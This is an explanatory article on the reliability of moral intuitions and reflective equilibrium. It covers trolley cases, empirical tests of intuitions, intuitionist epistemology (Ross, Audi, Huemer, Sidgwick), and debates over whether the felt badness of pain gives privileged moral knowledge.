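# The reliability of immediate moral intuitions, and reflective equilibrium

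## What moral intuitions are and how their reliability can be tested

A moral intuition is a moral judgement, or an impression that a moral claim is true, that arises without conscious inference from other beliefs. For example, someone who sees a man kick a dog usually thinks at once that the kick is wrong, without reasoning to that conclusion. Moral philosophers rely heavily on such reactions to support or reject theories, and in recent decades psychologists have run experiments on how the reactions arise and what changes them. Two recurring questions are when an intuition is good evidence about what is right or valuable, and when reflection should correct it. The best-known method of correction is reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts particular judgements and general principles to each other until they agree.

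The standard example of a conflict between feeling and reasoning is a pair of cases about a runaway trolley. The philosopher Philippa Foot devised the original story, and the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave it the two versions that most people now discuss. In the switch case in *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson 1985), a trolley's brakes have failed, its driver has fainted, and it is heading for five workmen who cannot get off the track in time. A bystander can throw a switch to turn the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one workman, who cannot get away either, instead of the five. Thomson holds that the bystander may throw the switch, though she grants that some people feel uneasy about it.

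In the footbridge case, the bystander is standing on a bridge over the track. Only a very heavy weight in the trolley's path will stop the trolley. A very large man next to the bystander is leaning over the railing, and a small shove would send him onto the track. The trolley would kill him and stop, and the five would live. Everyone Thomson asked about this case said the shove would be wrong.

The number of deaths is the same in both cases, so anyone who reasons only from that number has to treat them alike. Thomson looked for a principle that would distinguish them. The difference between killing and letting die does not separate the cases, because the bystander who throws the switch also kills someone. Thomson also thought it was not enough that the man on the bridge is used as a means. She imagined a side track that loops back towards the five, so that only the body of the one workman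 keeps the trolley from reaching them. The bystander now needs that man's body, and some people feel more discomfort than before, but Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference. She proposed that people may redirect an existing threat from more people to fewer, provided that the means they use do not themselves infringe anyone's rights. This permits turning the trolley but not toppling the man off the bridge, because only toppling him itself infringes someone's rights. She admitted that she did not find it clear why morality should contain such an exemption, and it appealed to her largely because it fitted people's intuitions about the cases. A philosopher who thinks that only the number of deaths matters would argue in the opposite direction, from that principle to the conclusion that the reluctance to push is a mistake. Which of them has the better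 case depends largely on how far that reluctance can be trusted.

### Feeling, seeming, belief and considered judgement

"Reluctance" is a loose word here, since several different things can go on in a person who imagines the footbridge.

A person who imagines putting their hands on the man's back may feel a jolt of aversion. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Fredrik Bjorklund define moral intuition in roughly this way, as a feeling of liking or disliking, or of good or bad, that appears suddenly in consciousness. Bedke objects in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, a survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that most philosophers who defend intuitions have something else in mind. They usually mean a seeming, in which the proposition that pushing the man is wrong strikes the person as true, much as a stick half in water looks bent. A proposition can seem true even to someone who doesn't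 believe it. Bedke's example is the act consequentialist, who holds that the right act is always the one with the best outcome. Such a person may still find it intuitively wrong to take the organs of a healthy, unwilling donor to save five patients, without believing that it is wrong.

An unreflective belief goes further than a seeming because the person accepts the proposition, though without having weighed it. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who argues that moral intuitions need outside support, uses "intuition" for beliefs of this sort. A considered judgement, in the political philosopher John Rawls's sense, is a moral judgement that a person makes confidently and calmly, with adequate information and nothing to gain from the answer. It may agree with the person's first reaction or overturn it. Critics of Rawls often use "intuition" and "considered judgement" interchangeably,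 but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the two differ because a considered judgement can rest on inference.

The philosopher Antti Kauppinen disputes these boundaries. He argues that moral emotions present the world as being a certain way (indignation presents an act as unjust), in which case some feelings are seemings. But the distinctions matter for interpreting the evidence, because a questionnaire records what people report, and a report could express any of the four. For this reason, Bedke doubts that many well-known experiments measured intuitions at all. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of the experimental literature, applies these distinctions less strictly and concentrates on judgements, because experimenters have trouble isolating an immediate reaction, judgements are what move people to act, and some people seem to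 accept their first reactions at face value. The two positions are compatible, since an experiment on judgements bears on intuitions to the extent that the participants accepted their intuitions unchanged. That seems more likely for a quick answer to an unfamiliar case than for a settled opinion on abortion.

Moral intuitions can be about general principles as well as particular cases, because "immediate" describes how a judgement arises rather than how general it is. Many people find it true without argument that promises create a reason to keep them. They also find it true that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. General and particular intuitions can also conflict. Bedke gives an example that goes back to the philosopher Peter Singer. Someone might judge that it is permissible to decline to give $5 that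 would save a child on the other side of the world, that it is wrong to walk past a child drowning in a pond when the rescue would cost $5 in shoe cleaning, and that physical distance does not in itself matter morally. These judgements cannot all be right unless the two children differ in some other way that matters. Since all three are intuitions, siding with "reason" against "intuition" would not resolve the conflict.

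### Reliability without an answer key

A way of forming judgements is reliable if it tends to produce correct ones. It need not be perfect, since even eyesight makes mistakes. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, treats a process as unreliable when the chance of error is large enough to destroy justification, and admits that the cut-off is hard to place. She quotes examples from Sinnott-Armstrong that give a rough idea. A belief is unjustified if it comes from a process that is wrong at least half the time, or if its holder should assign it a 0.45 probability of error.

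A belief is justified if a person is entitled to hold it, and philosophers disagree about how closely justification depends on reliability. Suppose a demon deceives someone so thoroughly that nothing that seems true to her is true. Some philosophers think she still has some justification for believing what seems true, because she has no reason to doubt it. Others think she has none, because her beliefs come from an unreliable process. Justification is non-inferential when a person has it without deriving the belief from other beliefs. Whether or not justification is inferential, a defeater can remove or weaken it. For example, someone who sees a stick that looks bent and then learns that it is standing in water no longer has good reason to think it is bent, even though it looks the same.

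The reliability of moral intuitions is hard to measure because, as Demaree-Cotton points out, there is no broad consensus on which moral propositions are true. A cook can check a kitchen scale with a weight of known mass, but ethics has no agreed equivalent. One could score people on claims that hardly anyone doubts, such as the wrongness of torture for fun, but a good score on easy questions would be little evidence of reliability in harder cases such as the footbridge dilemma. This objection from calibration comes from Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*. Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, describes the sceptical conclusion that Cummins and later critics draw: quirks of the human mind may deeply distort the theories that philosophers build on intuitions, and nobody can rule this out. Cummins grants that observation and theory depend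 on each other in science too, but there a theory can gain support by predicting an observation that then comes true. The nearest equivalent in ethics is a principle that gives the intuitive answer in a new case, which only tests the principle against another intuition.

### What indirect tests can show

Researchers have no independent list of correct moral answers, so they look for signs of error that they can detect without knowing the truth. The clearest sign is inconsistency across irrelevant changes. If a person judges that throwing the switch is wrong when the question mentions killing one, but would have judged it permissible had the question mentioned saving five, then at least one of the two judgements is false. Demaree-Cotton can conclude this without knowing which one. Psychologists call a change in judgement a framing effect when it is caused by a difference in presentation that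 does not bear on the moral question.

In this test, inconsistent answers establish a minimum error rate, but consistent answers may still be wrong, because a bias can be as steady as an insight. Suppose 100 people answer the same yes-or-no question in two wordings, the question has one correct answer, and 20 people change theirs. Each of the 20 is wrong once, so at least 20 of the 200 answers, or 10%, are wrong. If the other 80 people all agree with each other both times, their 160 answers are either all right or all wrong. The overall error rate is then either 10% or 90%, and the answers alone don't show which. If all 100 people agree and nobody changes their answer, the rate is either zero or 100%.

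The test also depends on a moral premise about which changes are irrelevant, as both Bedke and *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* acknowledge. Some changes are easy to classify. Demaree-Cotton's example is a scenario read out in a Scottish accent, and no serious moral theory would give the accent any weight. The trolley cases are much harder. Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene consider the difference between pushing a man and throwing a switch morally irrelevant, so they take the two verdicts as a sign of unreliability. Thomson holds that only the push infringes a right. The fact that people answer the two cases differently cannot show which view is correct.

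**Stability over time** can be tested in the same way, with the day on which people judge a case as the irrelevant change. *How stable are moral judgments* (2022) describes a study in which participants rated a set of sacrificial dilemmas twice, about a week apart. On average, 14% of the ratings amounted to a change of verdict. Such a change does not always count against the person, who may have met a good argument in the meantime. Stability is necessary for high reliability, since a method that keeps reversing itself on the same question must often be wrong. But it is far from sufficient, because a person can hold the same prejudice for forty years.

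**Agreement between people** looks more promising, because it draws on many people's judgments. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers to the trolley cases from 70,000 visitors to a website. In every country, more people endorsed the sacrifice in the switch case than in the footbridge case, with country averages of 81% and 51%. But these answers were far from the unanimous verdict against pushing that Thomson reported. Some of that gap may come from the sample, since the visitors chose to take part and about a third were young, college-educated men. Some may come from the question, which was what the man should do rather than what he may do.

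How strongly agreement supports a moral intuition depends on what causes the agreement. Similarly, a hundred witnesses who saw an accident from different windows are better evidence of what happened than a hundred people who read the same newspaper. Awad and colleagues attribute the shared ordering to basic cognitive processes common to all humans, but such processes would produce agreement whether or not the ordering is morally correct. Disagreement is somewhat more informative, because two people who contradict each other cannot both be right. But they may be disagreeing about facts. In Bedke's example, people who disagree about boiling lobsters alive may disagree only about whether lobsters feel pain.

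An intuition can also be tested by its **causal origin**. A thermometer deserves trust because temperature moves the mercury. If what produces an intuition has no connection with its truth, the intuition is not good evidence, and an argument to that effect is called a debunking argument. The 42-country data may contain an example. Fewer people endorsed pushing in countries where it is hard to form new relationships (the correlation with ease of forming them was 0.64), and Awad and colleagues suggest that people there have more to lose from an opinion that makes them look untrustworthy. If so, part of the reluctance to push has a source with no obvious bearing on whether pushing is wrong, although a correlation between countries is weak evidence for that. A successful debunking argument removes a reason for holding a belief but does not show that the belief is false. The test is also hard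 to pass, since there is no agreement on what a good origin for a moral belief would be. Bedke notes that some philosophers think moral facts cause nothing, and that they compare moral knowledge with mathematics, where numbers do not cause anyone's beliefs either.

The last test is whether an intuition **survives reflection**, meaning that the person still accepts it after checking the facts and considering other cases and the arguments against it. In Thomson's treatment of the loop, for example, an uneasy feeling did not survive. This test catches errors that come from haste, fear or a missed detail. It is weaker against errors that the person's other beliefs share, because the person relies on those beliefs when reflecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that a judgement can meet Rawls's conditions and still be grossly mistaken. Careful reflection has also led philosophers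 to incompatible conclusions. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, required any supposedly self-evident principle to be clear, to hold up under careful reflection, to fit with the others and not to be denied by experts. The principles he accepted led him to utilitarianism. W. D. Ross, who also examined his convictions carefully, arrived a generation later at seven basic duties and used them to argue that utilitarianism is false, so at least one of the two men was wrong despite his reflection.

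None of these tests can prove that an intuition is true, and philosophers disagree about whether an intuition can justify a belief without further support. Intuitionists about moral knowledge hold that some intuitions count as evidence on their own unless there is a specific reason to doubt them. Opponents such as Sinnott-Armstrong hold that the known sources of error give reason to doubt every moral intuition, so none can justify a belief until reflection or independent evidence supports it.

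## Philosophical arguments for trusting intuitions without further proof

Intuitionists usually support their view with a regress argument, which starts from the way people defend moral beliefs. Suppose Anna believes it is wrong to torture a cat for fun. If someone asks why, she might answer that it is wrong to cause suffering without a good reason, which is the defence that McMahan (2013), in *Moral Intuition*, offers for this belief. But her answer is another moral belief, and the same question applies to it. Her chain of reasons can continue in only four ways:

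1. It goes on for ever, although Anna does not have infinitely many beliefs to offer.
2. It circles back to a belief she has already used, which then forms part of its own support.
3. It stops at a belief she has no justification for, and such a belief cannot justify the ones that rest on it.
4. It stops at a belief she is justified in holding without support from any other belief.

Anna's original belief seems unjustified if her chain of reasons never ends, circles back on itself or stops at an unjustified belief. So either no moral belief is justified, or at least one belief is justified without inference from other beliefs.

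A sceptic can accept that no moral belief is justified. Coherentists hold that beliefs can justify each other as parts of a whole system. Other philosophers agree that the chain of justification stops at a justified belief but deny that this belief has to be moral. For example, Richard Brandt, whom McMahan discusses, defined wrongness in terms of the moral code that fully rational people would support for their own society. To rule this out, intuitionists add that non-moral premises alone never justify a moral conclusion. Facts about the cat's pain and the torturer's amusement do not establish that the torture is wrong unless suffering matters morally. With this addition, the argument implies that if any moral belief is justified, at least one must be justified without being inferred from other beliefs. The argument does not identify which one, so a person could accept it and still distrust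 every intuition about trolley cases.

### Three accounts of how intuitions justify beliefs

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross held that the basic moral truths are self-evident, meaning "evident without any need of proof, or of evidence beyond itself". These truths concern prima facie duties, which count for or against an act but can be outweighed by other considerations. Ross listed duties to keep promises, make up for past wrongs, show gratitude, be just, do good, improve oneself and avoid harming others. Bedke gives the example of someone who has promised to help another person move apartments but could do slightly more good by doing something else. If only the amount of good mattered, that person should break the promise. Ross thought a promise can outweigh such a small gain.

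Ross compared these self-evident truths to mathematical axioms, but he thought that people grasp them only after reaching a certain moral maturity, and that they do so through particular cases. He also denied that it is self-evident what someone should do when duties conflict. On his view, it is self-evident in the footbridge case that saving five people counts in favour of pushing the man and that killing him counts against it, but whether the push is wrong overall is a matter of judgement.

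Robert Audi defines self-evidence more exactly. On his account, a truth is self-evident if adequately understanding it is enough to justify believing it, and believing it on the basis of that understanding is enough for knowledge. Adequate understanding may take reflection. One of Audi's examples, that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild, may sound false until one thinks of a woman who carries an embryo for her daughter. His moral example is that if burning someone with a red-hot poker would cause them excruciating pain, that is a moral reason not to do it. Stratton-Lake (2016), in *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding*, stresses that such understanding justifies belief without compelling it, so a person can understand a self-evident truth and still doubt it.

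Many obvious moral claims are not self-evident in Audi's sense. Bedke borrows an example from the philosopher Sarah McGrath, the claim that it is wrong to encourage children to smoke. Someone who had never heard that smoking causes disease could fully understand this claim without being justified in believing it. It is also unclear why understanding should be enough to justify belief in the poker case. It is enough for the claim that vixens are female, because being female is part of what "vixen" means. Audi suggests that the concept of a moral reason similarly contains the idea of avoiding pain. But then anyone who rejected the poker claim would be making a conceptual mistake, and Bedke thinks people can disagree about moral claims while fully understanding the concepts involved.

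In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Michael Huemer (2008) treats intuitions as seemings that come before any reasoning. They can persist without belief, even in mathematics. For example, it seems true that for any description there is a set of exactly the things that fit it, and this still seems true to people who know that it leads to a contradiction. The contradiction appears when one asks whether the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself. Huemer's principle of phenomenal conservatism is that if something seems true to a person and she believes it for that reason, she has some justification for the belief, though a defeater can remove it. His account does not depend on what concepts contain, and unlike Audi's definition, it covers false claims as well as true ones.

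Huemer distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which support the opposite of an intuition, from undercutting defeaters, which only give a reason not to rely on it. If someone has the intuition that incest is wrong, a good argument that incest is permissible would be a rebutting defeater. Evidence that the intuition is a product of cultural or biological programming would be an undercutting one. Huemer holds that moral conclusions need moral premises, so he thinks rebutting defeaters have to draw on other moral intuitions, but undercutting defeaters can come from psychology and history.

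### Sidgwick's four conditions

Sidgwick, who wrote before all three, did not think it was enough for a claim to seem true. He warned that people easily mistake impulses, vague sentiments and familiar opinions for self-evident truths. He set four conditions for the highest attainable certainty: the claim must be clear, survive careful reflection, be consistent with whatever else the person accepts as self-evident, and not be denied by experts.

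The judgement that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge is fairly clear, because the story specifies who would die and how. Some people, including Thomson, still hold it after reflection, but others do not. It is consistent with the judgement that throwing the switch is permissible, provided that some difference between the two cases matters morally. It falls well short of general agreement. Singer and Greene reject it, and in Awad and colleagues' survey about half of the respondents in an average country endorsed the sacrifice.

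The transitivity of "better than" is the principle that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. It is clearer than almost any verdict on a case, and most people who think about it continue to find it true. It is harder to show that it is consistent with our other intuitions. The philosopher Stuart Rachels describes a series of imagined experiences that begins with one year of extreme ecstasy. Each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before but is slightly less pleasant. After 20 doublings the pleasure lasts more than a million years, and eventually it is barely noticeable. Each step seems to be an improvement, because the duration doubles and the intensity hardly drops. By transitivity, the last stage must then be better than the first, but to many people it seems worse. Anyone who shares all these intuitions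 has an inconsistent set. Rachels offers the series as a counterexample to transitivity, so experts do not all accept the principle either. Read strictly, Sidgwick's conditions rule out nearly every intuition. They are more useful for comparing intuitions, and transitivity meets them much better than the verdict on the footbridge does.

### Whether principles or cases deserve more trust

Huemer thinks this difference between an abstract principle and a verdict on a case is typical. Concrete intuitions, such as those about trolleys, and mid-level ones, such as that we have a duty to keep promises, concern matters about which people have strong feelings and cultures have specific rules. He also suspects that evolution has shaped them more than abstract ones. He contrasts the claim that killing deformed infants is acceptable with the claim that a being has a right to something only if it can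 desire that thing. The claim about rights arouses much less emotion, although the philosopher Michael Tooley used it to defend infanticide.

Abstract intuitions have a different weakness, because people judge generalisations by the typical cases that come to mind. For example, it seems true that an event would not have happened without its cause. But suppose two assassins shoot at the same man, and the bullet that arrives first kills him. The first shot caused his death, but without it he would still have died from the second. Most people give up the generalisation as soon as they hear this example. Mid-level principles are vulnerable both to this error and to the biases that affect concrete intuitions.

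Huemer makes an exception for formal intuitions, which constrain moral theories without evaluating anything themselves. Examples are transitivity and the principle that if it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, then it is wrong to do both. He thinks emotion and self-interest are unlikely to distort such intuitions, and he doubts that people accept them merely by generalising from typical cases. When people meet an apparent counterexample to transitivity, they call it a paradox rather than simply drop the principle. This reaction is suggestive, but it does not guarantee that the principle is true, since the mistaken claim about sets also seems true in general and its failure is a famous paradox.

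Formal principles can put pressure on moral views with much more content. Most people think there are ways of harming someone that are wrong even if they bring another person a slightly greater benefit. Huemer imagines two acts that each harm one person in such a way, with these effects on well-being:

| | Effect on one person | Effect on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Act A alone | −1 | +2 |
| Act B alone | +2 | −1 |
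| Both acts | +1 | +1 |

If A and B are each wrong, the formal principle implies that doing both is wrong, even though both people end up better off. A defender of the common view could reject the formal principle, accept that doing both is wrong, or hold that B is no longer a forbidden kind of harm when A accompanies it. Huemer does not claim to settle which reply is best. He is more confident that people should abandon much of conventional sexual morality, because attitudes to matters such as homosexuality and polygamy involve strong emotions and differ greatly between cultures.

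McMahan distrusts abstract intuitions because people accept principles before they know what those principles imply. The principle that one should always do whatever has the best consequences may seem plausible until one tries it on cases. He therefore prefers to start with cases people are confident about. An inquiry into abortion, for instance, might start from the judgement that killing a person is much worse than killing a mouse. It also seems worse to kill a dog than a mouse, apparently because the dog loses more by dying. But it seems no less wrong to kill an elderly person than someone in the prime of life, who would lose more. The wrongness of killing people therefore seems to need a different explanation, and one can then ask whether a fetus has the properties that explain it.

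McMahan still holds that principles ultimately justify moral judgements. He treats judgements about cases as evidence of what the principles are, much as observations are evidence for a scientific law. But he admits that the principles philosophers have so far drawn from cases often have little appeal of their own. One is the principle that an agent's intention affects whether an act is permissible. Such a principle organises the intuitions that led to it but gives them little independent support.

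Frances Kamm also builds principles from responses to cases. In a 1993 passage quoted by Allman and Woodward, she says that these responses are fallible judgements about what is permissible, not emotional reactions. *Off Her Trolley?* (Norcross 2008) quotes her later advice to consider as many case judgements as necessary, and not to dismiss one merely because it conflicts with a simple and plausible principle. One such principle is Singer's, that distance does not matter morally. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Intricate Ethics*, Kamm argues that anyone who accepts it must reject a range of common intuitions about people's greater responsibility for nearby victims and threats. Her method depends heavily on whose judgements it uses, and Norcross objects that almost nobody shares some of the judgements her arguments need, including philosophers who also reject consequentialism.

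Huemer and McMahan disagree less than their starting points suggest. McMahan doubts substantive principles but exempts formal ones, such as treating like cases alike. Huemer admits that formal principles cannot generate a moral theory by themselves. Any moral theory must therefore get its content from kinds of intuition that Huemer considers open to error. McMahan believes that people agree more about cases than about theories, which would favour starting from cases. The trolley survey only partly supports him, because the order of the two cases was the same across countries but people disagreed about the push itself.

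### Experience of particular events

The cases in this dispute are mostly imaginary, and McGrath (2025) points out in *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?* that verdicts on such cases are general claims about any situation of the kind described. She is interested in judgements about actual events, as when someone sees a frustrated parent hit a child in a parking lot and immediately thinks it was cruel. She argues that such experiences can correct earlier intuitions, because a person who saw nothing wrong with some kind of behaviour may learn that it is wrong by witnessing it.

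The philosopher James Hutton argues that moral experiences are emotions, not perceptions, and that the evidence they provide comes from emotion. He imagines Fred, a utilitarian who thinks slavery could be justified if it produced enough happiness, and who changes his mind after watching *Roots*, a television drama about slavery. Barney, who cannot feel emotion, watches it and does not change his mind. Wilma reads the book instead, feels emotion and changes her mind, so her new belief cannot rest on anything she saw. McGrath replies that the same belief can have different sources. A reader of *The Scarlet Letter* learns that the letter is scarlet without seeing it, and nobody infers from this that colour experience isn't visual. A utilitarian might also say that Fred simply learned from the drama how much enslaved people suffered, which he could take into account without giving up his theory.

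McGrath's proposal combines perception with emotion. Emotion draws attention to morally important features of a scene and helps the observer get from what she sees to a judgement. McGrath compares someone without such responses to a scientist who has read everything about colour but has never seen any. Her real-life example is Maria von Herbert, who studied Kant's ethics and wrote to him that she felt a vast emptiness and that nothing attracted her. McGrath also responds to the objection that emotions are too unreliable to be evidence. She argues that colour experience would still be colour experience if it systematically misled people, and that moral experience can justify beliefs when circumstances are favourable. Her account explains how an immediate reaction to a real event could be evidence, but it does not establish how often circumstances are favourable.

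### Intuitions that come from prejudice

Phenomenal conservatism seems to let prejudices justify beliefs. McMahan observes that the vast majority of white people in the American South before the Civil War thought it obvious that slavery was justified. If it seemed true to them, on Huemer's principle they had some justification for believing it.

Intuitionists can reply that this justification is easy to lose. Slaveholders profited from slavery and grew up among people who practised it, and either fact is an undercutting defeater. Huemer proposes screening for such defeaters routinely. He advises people to look for a large body of intuitions that fit together, and to distrust intuitions that favour themselves, endorse their own society's practices, or would tend to promote reproduction. The early abolitionists' conviction that slavery was wrong does much better on these criteria. McMahan finds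 no reproductive advantage in it and notes that such convictions generally go against both self-interest and received opinion. Audi can reply more briefly that the slaveholders' belief was not self-evident, because on his definition only truths can be. But a slaveholder could not tell by introspection whether he had grasped a truth or merely held a familiar opinion, so he would have needed the same screening.

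Screening is harder if most intuitions are contaminated, because a person who examines one intuition has to rely on others. The philosopher Sharon Street compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. In reply, Huemer imagines a detective who separately interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Two of them report the same number plate, and the other four each report a different one. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the shared number is probably right, since the chance of two or more witnesses picking the same wrong number at random is about one in 145 million. This reasoning works only if the witnesses have not conferred. People who grow up in the same society have influenced each other for years, so agreement between their intuitions is much weaker evidence.

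Philosophers disagree about whether an intuition that has to be checked before it is trusted can still justify a belief by itself. Sinnott-Armstrong, who relies partly on experiments about framing, thinks that anyone who knows about the distortions needs to confirm her intuitions, and that her justification is then inferential. Bedke reports that Nathan Ballantyne and Joshua Thurow disagree, arguing that a check may only remove a reason for doubt and so restore the intuition's original justification. Similarly, someone who sees a red wall and checks that no red lamp is shining on it still believes the wall is red because she sees it.

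### Disagreement between equally thoughtful people

Moral philosophers still disagree after years of thought, though one might expect them to converge if understanding a moral truth is enough to justify belief in it. Ross, for example, held that we have a duty to keep promises that is independent of the results, while Sidgwick's utilitarianism implies that there is no such duty. By Sidgwick's own standard of expert agreement, each man's dissent counts against the other's principles.

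Audi's account allows for this, since a person can understand a self-evident truth without believing it, but it does not help either party find out who is mistaken. Intuitionists also reply that many disputes concern only the weight of different considerations. Two people who disagree about pushing the man off the footbridge may agree that saving five lives counts in favour of it and that his death counts against it. Ross never claimed that the weights were self-evident, so this dispute is no objection to his view. On this reply, however, his self-evident truths settle few of the questions people argue about.

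Disagreement also threatens the justification that comes from seemings. Sinnott-Armstrong compares relying on an intuition that others do not share to relying on a thermometer picked at random from a box of a hundred, some of which are known to be unreliable. Bedke finds this too strong, because learning that other people see something differently does not always remove a person's justification for believing her own eyes. Audi and the philosopher David Enoch add that lacking an intuition may itself be some evidence that a person is a worse judge of the question. But each side can say this about the other, so it favours neither without independent evidence that one of them has a personal stake in the answer, for example, or is mistaken about the facts. Without such evidence, if both have considered the same arguments, each should probably be less confident than the intuition alone would make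 them.

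## The felt badness of pain as evidence about value

Most of the disputed intuitions are about things outside the person judging, such as pushing someone off a bridge or breaking a promise. Pain seems different, because someone who burns her hand on a stove seems to learn that the pain is bad just by feeling it. She can hardly be wrong that it hurts, even if she is wrong about what burned her. Some philosophers think this gives people moral knowledge that isn't open to the usual doubts about intuitions.

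The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who rejects the argument for this view, describes its general form in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022). Applied to pain, it runs as follows:

1. Each person is directly acquainted with how their own pain feels, just as they are with how red looks to them.
2. When someone is directly acquainted with a feature of an experience, there is little or no gap between how that feature seems and how it is.
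3. Badness is one of the features of pain with which people are directly acquainted.
4. So each person knows that their own pain is bad about as securely as they know how red looks to them.
5. Nobody is directly acquainted with the value of things outside experience, such as fairness or freedom.
6. So people know the badness of pain more securely than the value of anything outside experience.

Direct acquaintance is supposed to be awareness of an experience itself, with no judgement in between that could misrepresent it. Carlsmith doubts that this notion is clear, and he notes that beliefs about experience can be mistaken. For example, a person who expects a burn may briefly take a cold touch for a hot one. He accepts for the sake of argument that introspection gives people special access to how pain feels, but he disputes that it also gives them access to the badness of pain.

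### Two versions of the argument

The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette (2016) argues in *The feeling of value* that value is a quality of conscious experience. She first developed the theory in her dissertation, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (Hewitt 2008), where she claims that all unpleasant experiences, from pain to sadness, share a felt quality that only the word "badness" describes accurately. On her view, people get their concept of badness from feeling this quality, so any experience with it is bad in itself by definition. She adds in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things*, that the badness is the feeling itself, not a further property that depends on it.

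A burn, a bereavement and an attack of jealousy do not obviously share a feeling. Rawlette told 80,000 Hours that people cry from both physical and emotional pain, that the two involve some of the same brain areas, and that opioids reduce both pain and separation anxiety in animals. This is some evidence of a shared feeling, but experiences can share causes and effects without feeling alike, and a shared feeling need not be badness.

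The philosopher Neil Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, relies on the track record of introspection instead of a definition. People who attend to what their experiences are like usually describe them correctly. They can tell that pain is a bad experience in the same way they can tell that seeing a lemon is a bright one. He accepts that introspection, like eyesight, is sometimes wrong. He thinks that goodness is pleasure in the way that water is H2O, which people had to discover. Unlike Rawlette, he does not think that analyzing the word "good" can tell us what is good.

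Sinhababu's approach offers an answer to Cummins's objection that nobody can calibrate moral intuitions. *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* compares introspection to Galileo's telescope. The telescope gave correct results for distant objects on earth, so it was reasonable to trust it about the moons of Jupiter. Similarly, if introspection is right about the volume of sounds and the brightness of colours, it is reasonable to trust it about the badness of pain.

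### Carlsmith's objection

Carlsmith tests the argument on an imaginary witness, Wendell. Wendell's neighbour Phoebe is a physicist who has signed a public statement refusing to enter an experience machine, a device that would give her pleasant but illusory experiences. Another neighbour, Allan, thinks only pleasure and pain matter. He drugs Phoebe and puts her in the machine, where she will have more pleasure and less pain than in her real life. Wendell sees this and is certain that Allan has wronged her. He is also certain that the pleasure of a hot bath is good.

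Carlsmith grants that people's convictions about pleasure and pain are unusually strong. But the acquaintance argument is about where a conviction comes from, and strong convictions can come from any source. If Huemer is right that people have some justification for believing what seems true to them, Wendell has some justification for both of his beliefs. Anyone who wants him to keep the belief about the bath and give up the one about Phoebe has to show that only the first comes from a trustworthy source.

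Suppose first that value is non-natural, meaning that even a complete description of the world would not include it. Carlsmith counts conscious experiences as natural in this sense even if they are not physical. On the usual version of this view, non-natural properties cause nothing. People would therefore have the same moral beliefs even if eating bricks were good instead of pleasure, so it is hard to see how anyone could know which things are good. Acquaintance with pain does not help, because how pain feels is also a natural fact. A nihilist, who thinks that nothing is good or bad, can agree that pain feels bad and that people are not mistaken about how it feels, but still deny that anyone has a reason to prevent it. Carlsmith suspects that the argument appeals to people partly because they confuse feeling bad with being bad.

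A non-naturalist could reply that people have a separate faculty of rational intuition that detects value. But then Wendell could use that faculty to detect that Allan wronged Phoebe, and pain would have no special status. The non-naturalist could instead say that introspection detects non-natural badness. Carlsmith thinks this is the best non-naturalist version, but it is a much bolder claim than saying that introspection reveals how pain feels. The comparison with colour does not support it, because brightness is part of how yellow looks, whereas non-natural badness is by definition something beyond how pain feels. This reply also implies that non-natural facts influence what people believe and say, which conflicts with the common assumption that physical events have only physical causes.

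If value is a natural property, the problem of access is much less serious, because people can find out about natural properties in ordinary ways. But someone still has to show which natural property "bad" refers to. According to Carlsmith, that takes conceptual work on how the word picks out a property and empirical work on which property it picks out. Feeling pain does neither kind of work. Rawlette's theory depends mainly on its definition of badness, and Wendell may be directly acquainted with how pain feels, but not with the truth of that definition.

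### What defenders can answer

Rawlette can set aside the objection to non-naturalism, since she does not believe in any badness beyond the feeling. She still has to defend her definition against the standard objection, G. E. Moore's open question argument. It seems sensible to ask whether a particular pleasure is good, but the question would not be sensible if "good" just meant having that pleasant feeling. Rawlette's dissertation offers two explanations for why the question seems sensible. First, people also call things good when they are good all things considered, which depends on their consequences. A smoker who asks whether the pleasure of a cigarette is good may be thinking of lung cancer. Second, people mistake a value they associate with a pleasure for a property of the pleasure itself.

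Both explanations are plausible for the smoker, but less so for a nihilist who sets aside all consequences and associations and still finds the question open. Rawlette's claim about where the concept comes from is also not enough. Just as children may learn to count on their fingers even though numbers are not fingers, people could first get the idea of badness from pain and then correctly apply it to other things, such as what Allan did to Phoebe.

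Sinhababu can say that his argument does not require Wendell to accept any definition. But introspection's track record comes from features such as volume and brightness, which everyone agrees are part of experience. Carlsmith disputes that badness is also part of experience. Galileo's observations were easier to test, since other astronomers could predict where Jupiter's moons would be the next night and then look.

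Sinhababu tries to fill this gap with a theory of what moral feelings represent. When someone feels sad for a sad friend, her sadness represents the friend's feeling by resembling it. He suggests that horror similarly represents suffering by sharing its unpleasantness. If "bad" means whatever horror represents accurately, then suffering is bad. He only states this theory in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, but he argues for a version of it in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*. He reasons there that morality must be the same for all possible beings who have moral feelings, and that only resemblance could make pleasure represent the same thing for all of them. A critic could reply that this shows what would make such feelings universally accurate, but not that they are accurate about anything.

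Carlsmith also takes seriously what he calls the mystery view. Many people believe both that consciousness is not physical and that they say they are conscious because they are. If both beliefs are true, people somehow know about something non-physical, and perhaps they know about non-natural values in a similar way. But this would give no special support to beliefs about pain, because whatever explains such knowledge might also explain knowledge of mathematics, or Wendell's knowledge that Allan acted wrongly.

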